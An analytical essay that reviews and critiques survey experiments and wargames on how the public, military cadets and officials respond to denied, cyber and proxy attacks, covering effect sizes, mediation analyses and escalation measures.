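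These are points on an index, not percentages of people, so the 13.7 can't be compared with the 13-point cyber discount that Kreps and Schneider found. The effect in the first experiment was a little over half a standard deviation, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another. That is large for a change of one sentence in a news report. Denial also lowered average support, rated from 1 to 5, by 22% for airstrikes and 19% for war. These are relative falls, so a rating of 3.0 for airstrikes would drop to about 2.3.

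Every comparison is between a denial and an open claim, because nobody read that the attacker had said nothing. The gap could therefore reflect support lost because of the denial, support gained because of the foreign minister's boast, or both. For a government that would never admit to an attack, the useful comparison is between denial and silence. Bloch and McManus left that for later research, along with partial denials, but they expect both silence and partial denials to calm the public less than a full denial does. (States can also distance themselves from an attack by using proxies, which makes a modest difference to American reactions according to *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability*.)

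### What better evidence changed

When the attacker claimed the attack, Americans wanted about as strong a response against Qatar as against Iran. They wanted a weaker response against Qatar only when it denied the attack, presumably because they found its denial easier to believe.

Better evidence against Iran made little difference to people who had read Iran's admission, since they hardly needed more proof. Their average on the index was 62 in the first experiment and 68 in the third, which presented the better evidence. Among people who had read a denial, the average rose from 48 to 64, so the evidence seems to have restored most of the support lost to the denial. The two experiments took place ten months apart with different participants, and events in between could explain some of the change. But a general shift in opinion about Iran should have moved both groups by similar amounts.

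It's doubtful whether the first two experiments tested the denial of an obvious attack. Readers told that unnamed observers said some ships looked Iranian may well question whether Iran was responsible, and Bloch and McManus concede that the wording left room for doubt. These experiments have a lot in common with those in which the attacker's identity is uncertain.

The third experiment is the better test. Its effect was less than a quarter as large and was not significant in the preregistered analysis, though adjusting for demographic traits instead gives a significant effect of −4.2. When the responses were analyzed separately, the denial significantly lowered support for condemnation and sanctions, but not for airstrikes or war. Bloch and McManus conclude that "even a thin veneer of covertness reduces the escalation risk". The experiments support this well for attacks with thin evidence,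 but the claim is too strong for attacks with overwhelming evidence.

Iran's denial made people less sure of its guilt even in the third experiment. Respondents could rate Iran definitely not responsible (1), probably not responsible (2), probably responsible (3) or definitely responsible (4). Reading a denial lowered the odds of a higher rating about 20-fold in the first experiment and about 6-fold in the third. But the overall average in the third was 3.62, so people who read the denial must have averaged at least 3.25, even if everyone else chose 4. Most of those who became less sure had probably moved from "definitely" to "probably" responsible, and very few can have believed Iran.

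### How much each mechanism carries

Bloch and McManus used the same kind of mediation analysis that Shandler and colleagues used for anger. The table gives the estimated change in the index through each mechanism and, for the first two experiments, that change as a share of the total effect.

| Mechanism | Iran, observers only | Qatar, observers only | Iran, extensive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
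| Less certainty about the attacker | −4.4 (32%) | −12.1 (60%) | −5.3 |
| Less concern about reputation | −3.0 (22%) | −4.7 (23%) | −1.7 |
| Weaker sense of insult | −1.4 (10%) | −2.0 (10%) | −0.8 (not significant) |

Shares of the total effect make little sense for the third experiment. Doubt alone would have lowered the index by 5.3 points, but the total fall in that analysis was only about 2.5, so something else must have pushed support up by nearly 3 points. Perhaps people who were sure of Iran's guilt found the denial more provoking than an admission, which would fit the objection that denials insult people's intelligence. But the upward push was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. The paper reports shares of 46% for certainty and 61% for reputation, but Bloch and McManus warn that these are hard to compare, because they had to calculate the share for certainty by dividing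 the total effect by the indirect one.

The shares for the first experiment also depend on the method. Certainty accounts for 32% of the effect in the main analysis, 46% with demographic controls, and 21% in an analysis that allows the mechanisms to influence one another, as they would if people who doubted Iran's guilt also saw less at stake for America's reputation. In that last analysis, the three mechanisms together account for less than half of the effect. Certainty had the largest share and insult the smallest in every version of the analysis for the first two experiments.

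Respondents rated the possible responses before they answered the questions about certainty, reputation and insult. Someone who had just opposed airstrikes might have justified that choice by deciding that the evidence was weak, which would appear in the analysis as doubt causing restraint. Respondents also saw a reminder of the story before these questions. The questionnaire printed in the appendix gives each group the other group's reminder, so that people who had read a denial are told that Iran claimed the attack. This is probably a labelling mistake in the appendix, because over 93% of respondents later recalled correctly whether the attacker had denied the attack, which is unlikely if they had seen the wrong reminders.

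Comparing the first and third experiments is a better way to judge the role of doubt, because the researchers changed how strong the evidence was. Stronger evidence removed more than three-quarters of the effect of the denial, which suggests that doubt accounts for more than the third estimated in the mediation analysis. Doubt may not explain the whole reduction, however. Once satellite images are public, the victim's government can no longer pretend ignorance, so stronger evidence may also revive the concern about reputation.

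If denials work mainly by creating doubt, they should work better on people who distrust the news. Bloch and McManus found no consistent pattern in any of the traits they examined, and support fell by similar amounts among hawks (12.7 points) and doves (14.7 points). But in all three experiments, the denial had less estimated effect on people who trusted the news more. The effect shrank by 2.2, 2.6 and 0.8 points for each step up a five-point scale of trust. None of these estimates is significant at the 5% level, but the pooled estimate is about 1.8 points per step, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.4.

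That is one trait picked from five after seeing the results. Another, trust in other countries, showed the opposite of the expected pattern, with the people who trusted foreign nations most being the least affected by the denial. The pooled estimate is therefore only weak evidence for the paper's warning that declining trust in the media and government makes the United States a more attractive target for such attacks.

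### An explosion at a NATO base

An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon (2023), *Does plausible deniability work*, found no sign that denial restrains the public. They surveyed 854 US residents in May 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the scenario, which they describe in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, a major explosion hit a NATO base in Poland that sent weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts named Russia as the likely culprit but did not rule out an accident. Russia then either claimed or denied responsibility.

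The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for an airstrike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there. But the denial made people less willing to give in to Russia by stopping the weapons deliveries. Pischedda and Cheon had suggested that this might happen because a state that won't admit to an attack may seem unwilling to take greater risks, and because people may not trust its implied promise to stop once it gets what it wants. They concluded that denial reduces an attacker's leverage and does not protect it from escalation.

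| | Bloch and McManus | Pischedda and Cheon |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Ships sink two US oil tankers | Explosion at a NATO base in Poland |
| Accused state | Iran or Qatar | Russia |
| Evidence | Observers' reports, then extensive evidence in the third experiment | Russia the likely culprit, accident possible |
| Responses | Condemnation, sanctions, airstrikes and war, averaged | Airstrike and war, separately |
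| Respondents | 954, 477 and 492 | 854 |
| Effect of denial on support | Large fall in two experiments, small and uncertain fall in the third | No significant difference |

### How far the two results conflict

Pischedda and Cheon's summary doesn't give the size of the differences they found, but the sample size shows roughly what they could have detected. With about 427 people in each group, the 95% interval around a difference would extend about 0.13 standard deviations either way, or about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. They would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one in the first tanker experiment (0.58 standard deviations), but would have had only about an even chance of detecting one the size of that in the third (0.14). The chance was probably lower for a single question about airstrikes, since answers to one question are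 noisier than an average of four.

The NATO result is therefore compatible with the third tanker experiment, in which the denial also did not significantly reduce support for airstrikes or war. It conflicts with the first two tanker experiments, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The conflicting results are puzzling because the evidence against Russia was also incomplete. If people only cared about the evidence in the story, Russia's denial should have worked about as well as Iran's did in the first experiment. But Putin's warning was itself a kind of evidence, and many Americans in May 2022 were probably ready to believe the worst of Russia whatever it said. This would fit the finding by Jardine and colleagues that people rely on what they already think of a suspected country when the evidence is ambiguous. However, Iran was hardly trusted either, and its denial still had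 a large effect.

Fear of Russia is another possible explanation. Bloch and McManus expected denial to matter less when the attacker is powerful, because many people would oppose escalation in any case. If few respondents wanted to bomb Russian forces even after an open claim, a denial could not have lowered support much further. Support for condemnation or sanctions would have had more room to fall, but Pischedda and Cheon's two escalation questions were both about force.

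The target also differed. The explosion hit a base in Poland rather than American ships, so American pride was less directly involved, and there may have been less insult for a denial to reduce. The insult mechanism was weak even in the tanker experiments, however. An experiment that put Russia and Iran in the same scenario would separate the effect of the attacker from that of the target. Bloch and McManus recommend testing denials by Russia.

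### Why victims are surer than onlookers

When the evident attacker denies responsibility, the attacked country's government may have to convince allies as well as its own public. It may need allies to join in sanctions or accept a military response, and they often seem harder to convince. After unclaimed attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said that the evidence was insufficient. One explanation is that the victim has secret intelligence that it can't share. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways*, doubt that this explains every case, because the United States cooperates closely with Japan and Germany and was trying hard to persuade them.

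The researchers propose that anger explains the difference. Psychological research suggests that angry people feel more certain, want someone to blame, and pay less attention to evidence that doesn't fit. The victims of an attack are angrier than onlookers, so they would settle on the obvious suspect while onlookers with the same information remained unsure. They compare the victims to a murder victim's family and the onlookers to the jury at the trial.

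In a December 2019 survey experiment, 402 American adults read about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a wrecked building. Intelligence agencies and the media suspected the Sons of Freedom, an invented group from an invented country. Versions of the story differed in whether the attack hit the respondent's own country or a foreign one, and whether the group claimed responsibility. The table gives the share of people who blamed the Sons of Freedom and were at least somewhat confident. The percentages for claimed attacks were calculated from the regression in the article's online appendix.

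| Country attacked | Group claimed the attack | Group did not claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own | about 54% | 51% |
| A foreign country | about 55% | 34% |

When nobody claimed the attack, people whose country was the victim were 17 percentage points more likely than others to blame the group with confidence. The interval runs from about 3 to 31 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. When the group had claimed the attack, there was no gap. The theory predicts this, because a claim leaves little doubt about who was responsible and so little room for anger to affect blame. The evidence that the two gaps differ is weaker, since the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

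The evidence that anger is the cause is also limited. About 33% of people whose own country was attacked chose anger as the word that best described their feelings, compared with 20% of the others. In the appendix, Pischedda and colleagues estimate that anger raised confident blame by 2.6 percentage points, which is statistically significant but small compared with the 17-point gap. They could not run the usual sensitivity analysis, because it doesn't work when anger and blame are both yes-or-no measures. Respondents also reported their feelings after naming a culprit, so some may have been angry because they had found someone to blame.

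The groups differed as much in confusion as in anger, and 27% of the people who read about an attack on a foreign country chose confusion, compared with 12% of the others. People may find an attack on an unnamed foreign country harder to picture, which would make them less sure who did it even if anger had no effect.

Bloch and McManus expect doubt to affect onlookers at least as much as victims, partly because third countries may welcome an excuse to stay out. The experiment by Pischedda and colleagues supports this. The lack of a claim lowered confident blame by about 20 points among onlookers and by only 2 or 3 among victims. In the tanker experiments, by contrast, denial made Americans much less certain about an attack on their own ships. The results may differ because a group that says nothing raises less doubt than a foreign minister who denies involvement. With about 100 people in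 each experimental group, the true fall among victims could also be 15 points.

Pischedda and colleagues studied whom people blame but did not ask about retaliation. Even powerful countries don't always use force against a suspected attacker. After the unclaimed bombing of the American destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, the US government suspected al-Qaeda, but Presidents Clinton and Bush both chose not to retaliate because they lacked firm proof.

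## How military cadets answer cyberattacks and attacks by proxies

A state can also try to avoid blame for an attack by having a proxy carry it out. In 2019, Houthi rebels aligned with Iran claimed responsibility for attacks on Saudi oil facilities, and Iran denied any involvement despite video evidence to the contrary. Sukin and Hedgecock group proxy attacks with cyberattacks because both let a state distance itself from the harm. Even a state that is widely known to arm and pay a group can claim that the group acted on its own.

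Sukin and Hedgecock tested how future US Army officers would respond to cyberattacks and attacks by proxies. They concluded that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but retaliation milder. Their evidence for milder retaliation is good, but the higher rate of escalation comes largely from how they counted it.

### Likelihood and intensity

On a ten-rung ladder of conflict, from a minor computer intrusion to all-out war, the intensity of retaliation is the rung of the reply, and the likelihood of escalation is the chance that the reply is on a higher rung than the attack. Answering a rung 1 attack at rung 3 is therefore an escalation. Answering a rung 9 attack at rung 8 is a de-escalation, although it does far more damage than the rung 3 reply.

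Sukin and Hedgecock place deniable attacks on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. They follow Lin-Greenberg's *Evaluating Escalation* (2023), which ranks military actions partly by the means a state uses. Lin-Greenberg ranks actions higher when they are more physically present and visible on the battlefield, so a cyberattack ranks below a bombing that does the same damage.

The two researchers wanted to reconcile two arguments about deniable attacks. One is that such attacks force the victim to escalate. Destroying a proxy's camp does little harm to its sponsor, so the victim may have to strike the sponsor to prevent more attacks. The other is that deniability restrains the victim, because anyone who believes the denial will see retaliation as unjust.

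Sukin and Hedgecock argue that moving up a rung of the escalation ladder carries little risk near the bottom but is dangerous near the top, so states should escalate more often after low-level attacks. But jumping many rungs at once may convince the enemy that war is inevitable, so states should move up only a little, and their replies to low-level attacks should remain fairly mild. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2018) similarly argues that drones lead states to use force more often but help to limit escalation.

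### Twelve casualties in Somalia

The respondents were 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, 89% of them in their last two years. The academy teaches cadets about cyber operations and escalation, and most become army officers when they graduate. Junior officers plan operations and help choose targets, though they don't decide whether to bomb Iran.

All the cadets read that a small American force was in Somalia to train and assist local troops fighting piracy and terrorism. An attacker had "just crossed the Somali border" and engaged US forces in a coastal city. The casualties were four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The researchers randomly varied whether this was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor. About 120 cadets read each of the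 six versions.

The cadets then chose the response they most preferred. The options were a physical operation, a cyber operation or sanctions, each against either a state or the insurgents, as well as a denunciation or no response.

Sukin and Hedgecock chose Iran because it has strong cyber forces, sponsors groups that have attacked Americans, and has no nuclear weapons. The cadets might have held back out of fear if the attacker had nuclear weapons.

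The cyber version is hard to picture because hackers don't need to cross a border, and the scenario doesn't explain how a cyberattack in a coastal city injured or killed twelve people. Some cadets may have imagined armed men who also used computers, which would make the two kinds of attack seem more alike than the researchers intended.

No version of the scenario includes a denial. The cadets read who had attacked, whereas Bloch and McManus had a foreign minister deny the attack on the tankers. Sukin and Hedgecock count silence as an implicit denial and treat cyber means and proxies as sources of deniability. The experiment therefore measures how cadets' responses vary with the means of attack and the attacker, and deniability is the researchers' explanation for the differences.

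That explanation fits the groups only loosely. Among cadets who read about the Iranian-sponsored group, 71% thought its ties to Iran were strong. Of the 245 who read about a group with no stated sponsor, 141 guessed that a state was behind it, most often Iran (44) or China (29).

### A preference for matching the attack

About a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with physical force, while only 12% answered a physical attack with a cyber operation.

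The attacker's identity strongly affected whom the cadets wanted to hit. When the Iranian army attacked, 27% chose a physical strike on Iran, compared with 7% when the attacker was an Iranian-sponsored group. After an attack by a group with no stated sponsor, 72% wanted to retaliate against the group and 8% against the state they thought most likely to be behind it.

The table shows how each change in the scenario affected the percentage of cadets who chose a given response, adjusted for traits such as sex, party and opinion of Iran.

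| Preferred response | Cyberattack instead of physical attack | Iranian-sponsored group instead of Iran's army | Unsponsored group instead of Iran's army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strike, cyber or physical | +6 (not significant) | +5 (not significant) | +10 |
| Cyber strike | +32 | +1 (not significant) | −2 (not significant) |
| Any strike on a state | +6 (not significant) | −32 | −34 |
| Physical strike on a state | −8 | −21 | −24 |

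The bottom row is the main evidence that deniability lowers the intensity of retaliation. Cadets chose a physical strike on another country, the harshest option available, less often after a cyberattack and much less often after an attack by insurgents. The two rows about strikes on a state leave out 94 cadets, probably mostly those who thought the unsponsored group had no state behind it.

When Sukin and Hedgecock ranked all the responses on a scale from 0 to 6, they again found milder retaliation after more deniable attacks. They attributed this mainly to a preference for retaliating by the same means and against the same sort of opponent. Leal and Musgrave similarly found that American civilians prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack.

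The figures also give a rough estimate of the cyber discount among cadets. If 12% chose a cyber strike after a physical attack, about 44% must have done so after a cyberattack. Adding the third who chose physical force gives 77% who wanted some kind of strike after a cyberattack, and therefore about 71% after a physical one. Without the 12% who chose a cyber strike, about 60% wanted physical force after a physical attack, compared with a third after a cyberattack. This gap of some 26 points is twice the one Kreps and Schneider found. However, the cadets had to choose a single response, and some who preferred a cyber strike might also have accepted an airstrike.

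### Why escalation looks more common after cyberattacks

The other main result seems to show the opposite. Sukin and Hedgecock report that 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0% after a physical attack.

The researchers counted a response as proportional if it used the same means as the attack and was aimed at whoever carried it out. They counted it as an escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force or an attack by insurgents with a strike on a state, even if it was milder in the other respect. A cyber strike on Iran in reply to an armed attack by insurgents was therefore an escalation. They always counted sanctions, denunciations and doing nothing as de-escalation.

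Every cadet chose from the same options, which is a problem because the room to escalate depended on the attack. A cadet who read that insurgents carried out a cyberattack could escalate in three ways, by striking the insurgents physically, striking Iran physically or striking Iran with a cyberattack. A cadet who read that the Iranian army carried out an armed attack couldn't escalate, because the harshest option, a physical strike on Iran, only matched the attack. Someone who wanted to send a few commandos and someone who wanted to destroy Tehran would both have had to choose it, and both would count as proportional.

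Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledged the problem and compared the cadets' answers with what random choices would produce. For a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, random choices would be 43% de-escalation, 14% proportional responses and 43% escalation, while the cadets' answers were 16%, 30% and 54%. For a physical attack by the same group, random choices would be 57%, 14% and 29%, in the same order, while the cadets' answers were 43%, 48% and 9%.

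These baselines assume seven response options. After the cyberattack, three are milder than the attack, one matches it, and three count as escalation. The article lists eight options, so the researchers probably merged two of the non-military ones. With eight, the first baseline would be 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The baselines for all six versions use the same counting rules. The article gives the actual percentages only for the Iranian-sponsored group, but the others can be calculated from its averages if the groups were equal in size.

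| Attack | Options that count as escalation | Escalation if cadets chose at random | Actual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by Iran's army | 2 of 7 | 29% | about 27% |
| Cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored group | 3 of 7 | 43% | 54% |
| Cyberattack by unsponsored group | 3 of 7 | 43% | about 41% |
| Physical attack by Iran's army | 0 of 7 | 0% | 0% |
| Physical attack by Iranian-sponsored group | 2 of 7 | 29% | 9% |
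| Physical attack by unsponsored group | 2 of 7 | 29% | about 6% |

If cadets chose at random, they would escalate, on average, after 38% of cyberattacks and 19% of physical attacks. This 19-point gap is a little over half of the 36-point gap that Sukin and Hedgecock observed. Some cadets saw no state behind the unsponsored group, and so presumably had no state to strike. Accounting for them lowers both averages but leaves the gap at about 20 points.

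Cadets escalated after cyberattacks 40.7% of the time, which is close to the rate expected by chance. The rest of the gap comes from physical attacks, after which they escalated much less than expected by chance. So the cadets as a whole were not unusually likely to escalate after cyberattacks, although those who read about the Iranian-sponsored group exceeded their baseline.

The menu of responses can account for the whole effect of proxies on the rate of escalation. Cadets escalated after 13.5% of attacks by Iran's army and 27.5% of attacks by the two insurgent groups, a gap of 14 points. Choosing at random from the menu would produce a gap of 16 to 21 points.

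### The same responses under two labels

Random choice is still a poor baseline for judging the menu's effect, because cadets don't choose at random. A better baseline is how they would choose if they had firm preferences and ignored the means of attack.

After a physical attack by the Iranian-sponsored group, 48% of cadets chose a physical strike on the group, which counted as proportional, and 9% chose a physical or cyber strike on Iran, which counted as escalation. In total, 57% chose one of these three responses, compared with 54% after a cyberattack by the same group, when all three counted as escalation.

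The cadets chose these three responses at about the same rate after both attacks. The 3-point difference is well within the margin of error, which is about 13 points for groups of this size. But the published escalation rate is 54% after the cyberattack and 9% after the other attack, because the same strike on the insurgents counts as escalatory after the cyberattack and proportional after the other.

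Sukin and Hedgecock argue that their measure reflects a real feature of conflict, since a state attacked at the top of the escalation ladder has little room to go higher. They are right that this matters to an attacker. A third of these cadets would have answered with physical force even if the attacker had used malware in the hope of keeping the conflict online. But this result doesn't show that deniability provoked the cadets. A person who always wants to shoot back will escalate after a cyberattack but not after a shooting, even if she is equally angry about both.

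Showing that the answers weren't random doesn't solve the problem, because someone who always chooses to shoot back isn't answering at random. The researchers also counted one kind of escalation at a time, such as moving from cyber to physical force. That measure has the same flaw, because nobody can make that move after an attack that was already physical.

A fairer test uses a choice that was equally open to cadets in every version, such as whether to strike back at all. Cyber means raised the share of cadets who wanted a strike by 6 percentage points (interval from about zero to 12). Sponsored insurgents raised it by 5 points, which could easily be chance, and unsponsored insurgents raised it by 10. Deniable attacks may make military retaliation slightly more likely, but the effect is far smaller than the gap between 40.7% and 5.0% suggests.

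### What the cadets said about their choices

Sukin and Hedgecock asked the cadets to explain their choices and concluded that they were trying to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. Many of the quoted answers fit this conclusion. One cadet who wanted to strike the Iranian-backed group described the strike as "getting the point across in the safest manner". Another thought that if there were no response, the attackers would believe they could do it again, and preferred a cyberattack because a physical one might escalate the conflict too far.

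The word counts suggest that fairness mattered at least as much. Words beginning with "proport", such as "proportional", appeared 89 times, compared with 18 for "deter" and 49 for "escal". The word "eye" appeared 25 times, probably mostly in "an eye for an eye". Cadets could care about deterrence without using the word, and "message" and "future" also appeared fairly often. But many of them seem to have chosen a matching response because they thought it was just, which would explain the preference for replying in kind even if they weren't thinking about escalation.

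More vengeful cadets were also more likely to choose an escalatory response. One statement used to measure vengefulness was that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed, and 61.5% of cadets agreed with it. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, so the public may choose each response at different rates, though it would probably also prefer a response that matches the attack.

### Less blame but no less demand for force

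Only a few cadets mentioned that the United States might look unjust if it hit Iran for something an Iranian proxy had done. Scott Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability* (2024) examined blame more directly, using experiments in three surveys of Americans. Respondents read about hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and Williamson compared their reactions when the government had used a proxy and when it had not.

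Using a proxy modestly reduced how much people blamed the foreign government. It also reduced demands for sanctions on that government's senior leaders, but did not affect attitudes toward more forceful American responses. A small effect could have gone undetected, but the results give a sponsor little reason to expect that a proxy will protect it from calls for military action.

This seems to contradict the cadet experiment, in which Iran's use of a proxy cut support for a physical strike on Iran from 27% to 7%. One difference is that the cadets could choose only one response. Suppose 30% of people would support a strike on Iran whether it attacked directly or through a proxy. If two-thirds of them would rather strike the proxy when there is one, only 10% would choose to strike Iran, although none of them has become less willing to do so. A survey with a separate question about each response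 would still find 30% support for striking Iran.

A survey in Creed Napier's Stanford doctoral thesis, *At arm's distance* (2023), points to the same explanation. People were more willing to retaliate against a proxy than against the state behind it, but in most cases using a proxy did not significantly reduce support for escalation against the state. People appear to prefer the proxy as a target without becoming less supportive of action against the state.

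Governments in real crises have acted more like the cadets. *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues, 2022) found that states were more likely to respond with violence when a proxy had set off the crisis, whether or not the proxy had used violence. According to START, the University of Maryland terrorism research consortium where the team worked, states usually directed that violence at the proxy, not its sponsor. Napier found that 86% of violent responses to a proxy targeted the proxy, and that the sponsor then attacked the defending state in only 20% of those cases.

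Here, too, violence became more likely while its consequences for the sponsor became less severe. But both studies used data from the International Crisis Behavior project, so they are not independent. States also choose when to use proxies, so crises that involve proxies differ from other crises in ways that may also affect the response. Napier found, for example, that weaker states were more likely to hide their support for rebels fighting a stronger neighbour.

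In Napier's survey, a denial by the attacking state changed public opinion by only 5.4%, whereas the defending government could raise support for retaliation by 24.5% by blaming that state. If these figures hold up, how much a proxy protects its sponsor depends heavily on whether leaders in the attacked country accuse the sponsor.

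## Whether officials and wargame players respond as the public does

If a government can raise support for retaliation by naming a culprit, as in Napier's survey, leaders create some of the opinion that surveys measure. Surveys can help predict retaliation only if opinion also affects what leaders do, or if leaders react to attacks much as the public does.

### How voters might affect a decision

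Suppose malware has destroyed an American power plant and killed people, and the president is choosing between sanctions and an airstrike. She might order the airstrike because she expects voters to punish her for looking weak. She might ignore the polls but favour airstrikes anyway, having won office because voters preferred her to a more dovish rival. Or voters might have no influence on her, and she might be as angry as they are about the deaths.

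A survey could predict a leader's choice in any of these cases, but each has its own limits. Fear of voters matters less if the attack is secret or the leader can't run again. A president elected as a hawk will still be one in both situations, but the public may have changed its mind since the election. Anger that leaders share with the public doesn't depend on elections, so surveys could also help predict how generals and autocrats respond.

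Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, tested two ways public opinion could affect decisions about force: leaders may respond to it, and voters may choose leaders partly for their security policies. They presented members of the Israeli parliament with a military crisis and randomly varied what they read about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected heavy political damage if they went against the public. In separate experiments, Israeli and American citizens judged parties or candidates whose features varied at random. Security policy affected their choices about as much as economic or religious policy did.

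This experiment is good evidence that opinion can influence politicians, because the researchers randomized what the politicians believed about it. But the members read a clear statement of what the public wanted, whereas a leader in the first days after a cyberattack may have no polls and have to guess. The members also only said what they would do, and most legislators don't order airstrikes.

Lin-Greenberg expects domestic politics to matter more to elected politicians than to military officers, who may worry instead that an unpunished attack will damage their country's reputation for resolve. Officers still influence the response because they write the plans from which politicians choose.

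Surveys on retaliation measure how many people support an airstrike, but a president worried about losing votes needs to know how many would vote against her for choosing sanctions instead. She has a good deal of freedom to choose sanctions if 45% support airstrikes but only 5% care enough to change their vote, and less if 20% support airstrikes and all of them would vote against her.

### Comparing officials with the public

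Kertzer (2022), in *Re-assessing elite–public gaps in political behavior*, examined whether officials and other elites react as ordinary people do. He compared 162 pairs of treatment effects from experiments run on both elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists overstate the differences in how the two groups make decisions, and that many of the differences in their opinions come from who the elites are rather than from their expertise.

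Kertzer's comparison of treatment effects is the most useful part of his result for studies of retaliation. Officials could be much less willing than the public to bomb, yet their willingness could fall by a similar amount when the attack uses malware instead of explosives. If 30% of officials would bomb after a conventional attack and 17% after a cyberattack, their cyber discount would be 13 points, the same as the one Kreps and Schneider found, although both percentages would be far lower than the public's. Kertzer's result makes it reasonable to estimate officials' discount from a public survey, but gives less reason to estimate their percentages that way.

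In the cadet experiment, West Point cadets were also less likely to choose physical force after a cyberattack. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed a large online nuclear wargame. Games with more players who had a degree, knew about nuclear issues or had worked in national security were about as likely as other games to involve nuclear use. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Past work in national security is also a weak proxy for serving as a defence minister.

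### Whether a cyberattack fulfils a threat of force

Leaders often threaten retaliation before they decide on it. The penalty that voters impose on a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down is called an audience cost. Researchers usually measure it by comparing approval of a leader who stayed out of a dispute with approval of one who threatened force and did nothing. If approval is 50% in the first case and 35% in the second, the audience cost is 15 points. (These figures are invented.)

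A leader who threatened force and then launched a cyberattack could end up anywhere from about 35% to about 50%, depending on whether voters think she kept her word. Ryan Shandler's *Cyber conflict & domestic audience costs* finds that people count even inconsequential cyberattacks as forceful enough, which puts her near 50%. If so, majority support for force need not push her into an airstrike.

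Token cyberattacks make threats easier to fulfil but also less convincing. An adversary may believe a threat of force partly because it knows the leader would lose public support for bluffing. Suppose a token cyberattack reduces this loss, the audience cost, from 15 points to 3. The leader can then threaten airstrikes, carry out a minor cyberattack instead and lose little support, so the adversary has less reason to fear the airstrikes.

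Voters must also learn of the cyberattack, and governments often keep such operations secret. In June 2019, though, newspapers reported that the United States had launched a cyberattack on Iran in response to the shooting down of a $130 million US Navy drone. President Trump said it "made a big, big difference" that the drone had no crew. The episode fits Shandler's finding but can't confirm it, because the loss of a drone may not have created much demand for force.

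A retaliatory cyberattack may also be a poor substitute once people have died, since the public no longer seems to prefer cyber weapons after a deadly cyberattack.

### Do cyber options calm a crisis?

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano argue that cyber operations give states a way to respond without military escalation. They reported a survey experiment in *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Between December 2018 and January 2019, the polling company YouGov questioned about 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents advised Green, an invented country in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green could respond by cyber means.

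Only 9.9% of Americans, 15.8% of Russians and 5.5% of Israelis wanted to escalate. These shares varied little across the four versions of the crisis, from 8% to 11% in the United States, 14% to 17% in Russia and 5% to 6% in Israel.

Adding up the published counts for the three countries shows how little the cyber options changed.

| Recommended response | With cyber options | Without cyber options |
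|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 (46%) | 680 (45%) |
| Respond in proportion | 651 (44%) | 663 (44%) |
| Escalate | 156 (10%) | 155 (10%) |

This is strong evidence that having cyber weapons doesn't make people more aggressive, but weak evidence that it calms them, because people with the weapons were no more likely to de-escalate than people without them. Jensen and Valeriano reported that Russians with cyber options were more inclined to de-escalate, but the difference, 53% against 49%, could easily be due to chance in groups of 500.

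Cyber options could still calm a crisis by replacing more dangerous responses. Among Americans, 110 recommended a show of military force when they had no cyber options, and 66 did when they had them. Jensen and Valeriano saw a parallel with the 2019 crisis with Iran. But people with cyber options had a longer list, so they picked the other responses less often. Private diplomatic warnings fell from 179 to 144 and sanctions on individuals from 125 to 88. Americans chose non-cyber responses in this category 28% less often, and shows of force 40% less often. Some of the replacement therefore seems specific to military force, but much of it would have happened with any new options.

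In the United States, the number of people who recommended limited military strikes also fell, from 19 to 7. Again, fewer people chose each of the other escalatory responses except calling for war, so the longer list probably explains part of the drop.

### What happens in a wargame

In a wargame, players act as decision-makers in an imaginary crisis. Unlike survey respondents, they usually spend hours on it and have to argue with one another. Schneider studied American government wargames held between 2011 and 2016. According to the Atlantic Council's summary of her findings, officials were reluctant to use offensive cyber weapons, used them only after conventional strikes, and worried that doing so would increase the risk of nuclear war. Members of the public choose nearly the opposite order, since they tend to see a cyberattack as a milder step than a missile strike.

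Jensen and David Banks ran games for military officers and university students. In one, players took the side of China or the United States in a dispute in the South China Sea. According to The Monkey Cage, players often tried to de-escalate and rarely used offensive cyber operations, and those playing China preferred to gather intelligence and wait. Jensen and Banks found a similar preference for restraint when they turned the game into a survey. In another survey, about a conflict inside a weak state, respondents escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time when the government was authoritarian and 18% when it was democratic. A forecast based only on what Americans want their own government to do could therefore miss how they expect other governments to behave.

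Restraint was less common in a larger game with higher stakes. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) had 580 players form 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. Most players were Americans, and 56% were senior professionals. In the milder of two crises, a neighbour with equal forces had claimed a border region and stirred up an uprising there. In the more severe one, the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

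The researchers randomly varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time, and whether the team learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The teams wrote down their plans, but no opponent responded.

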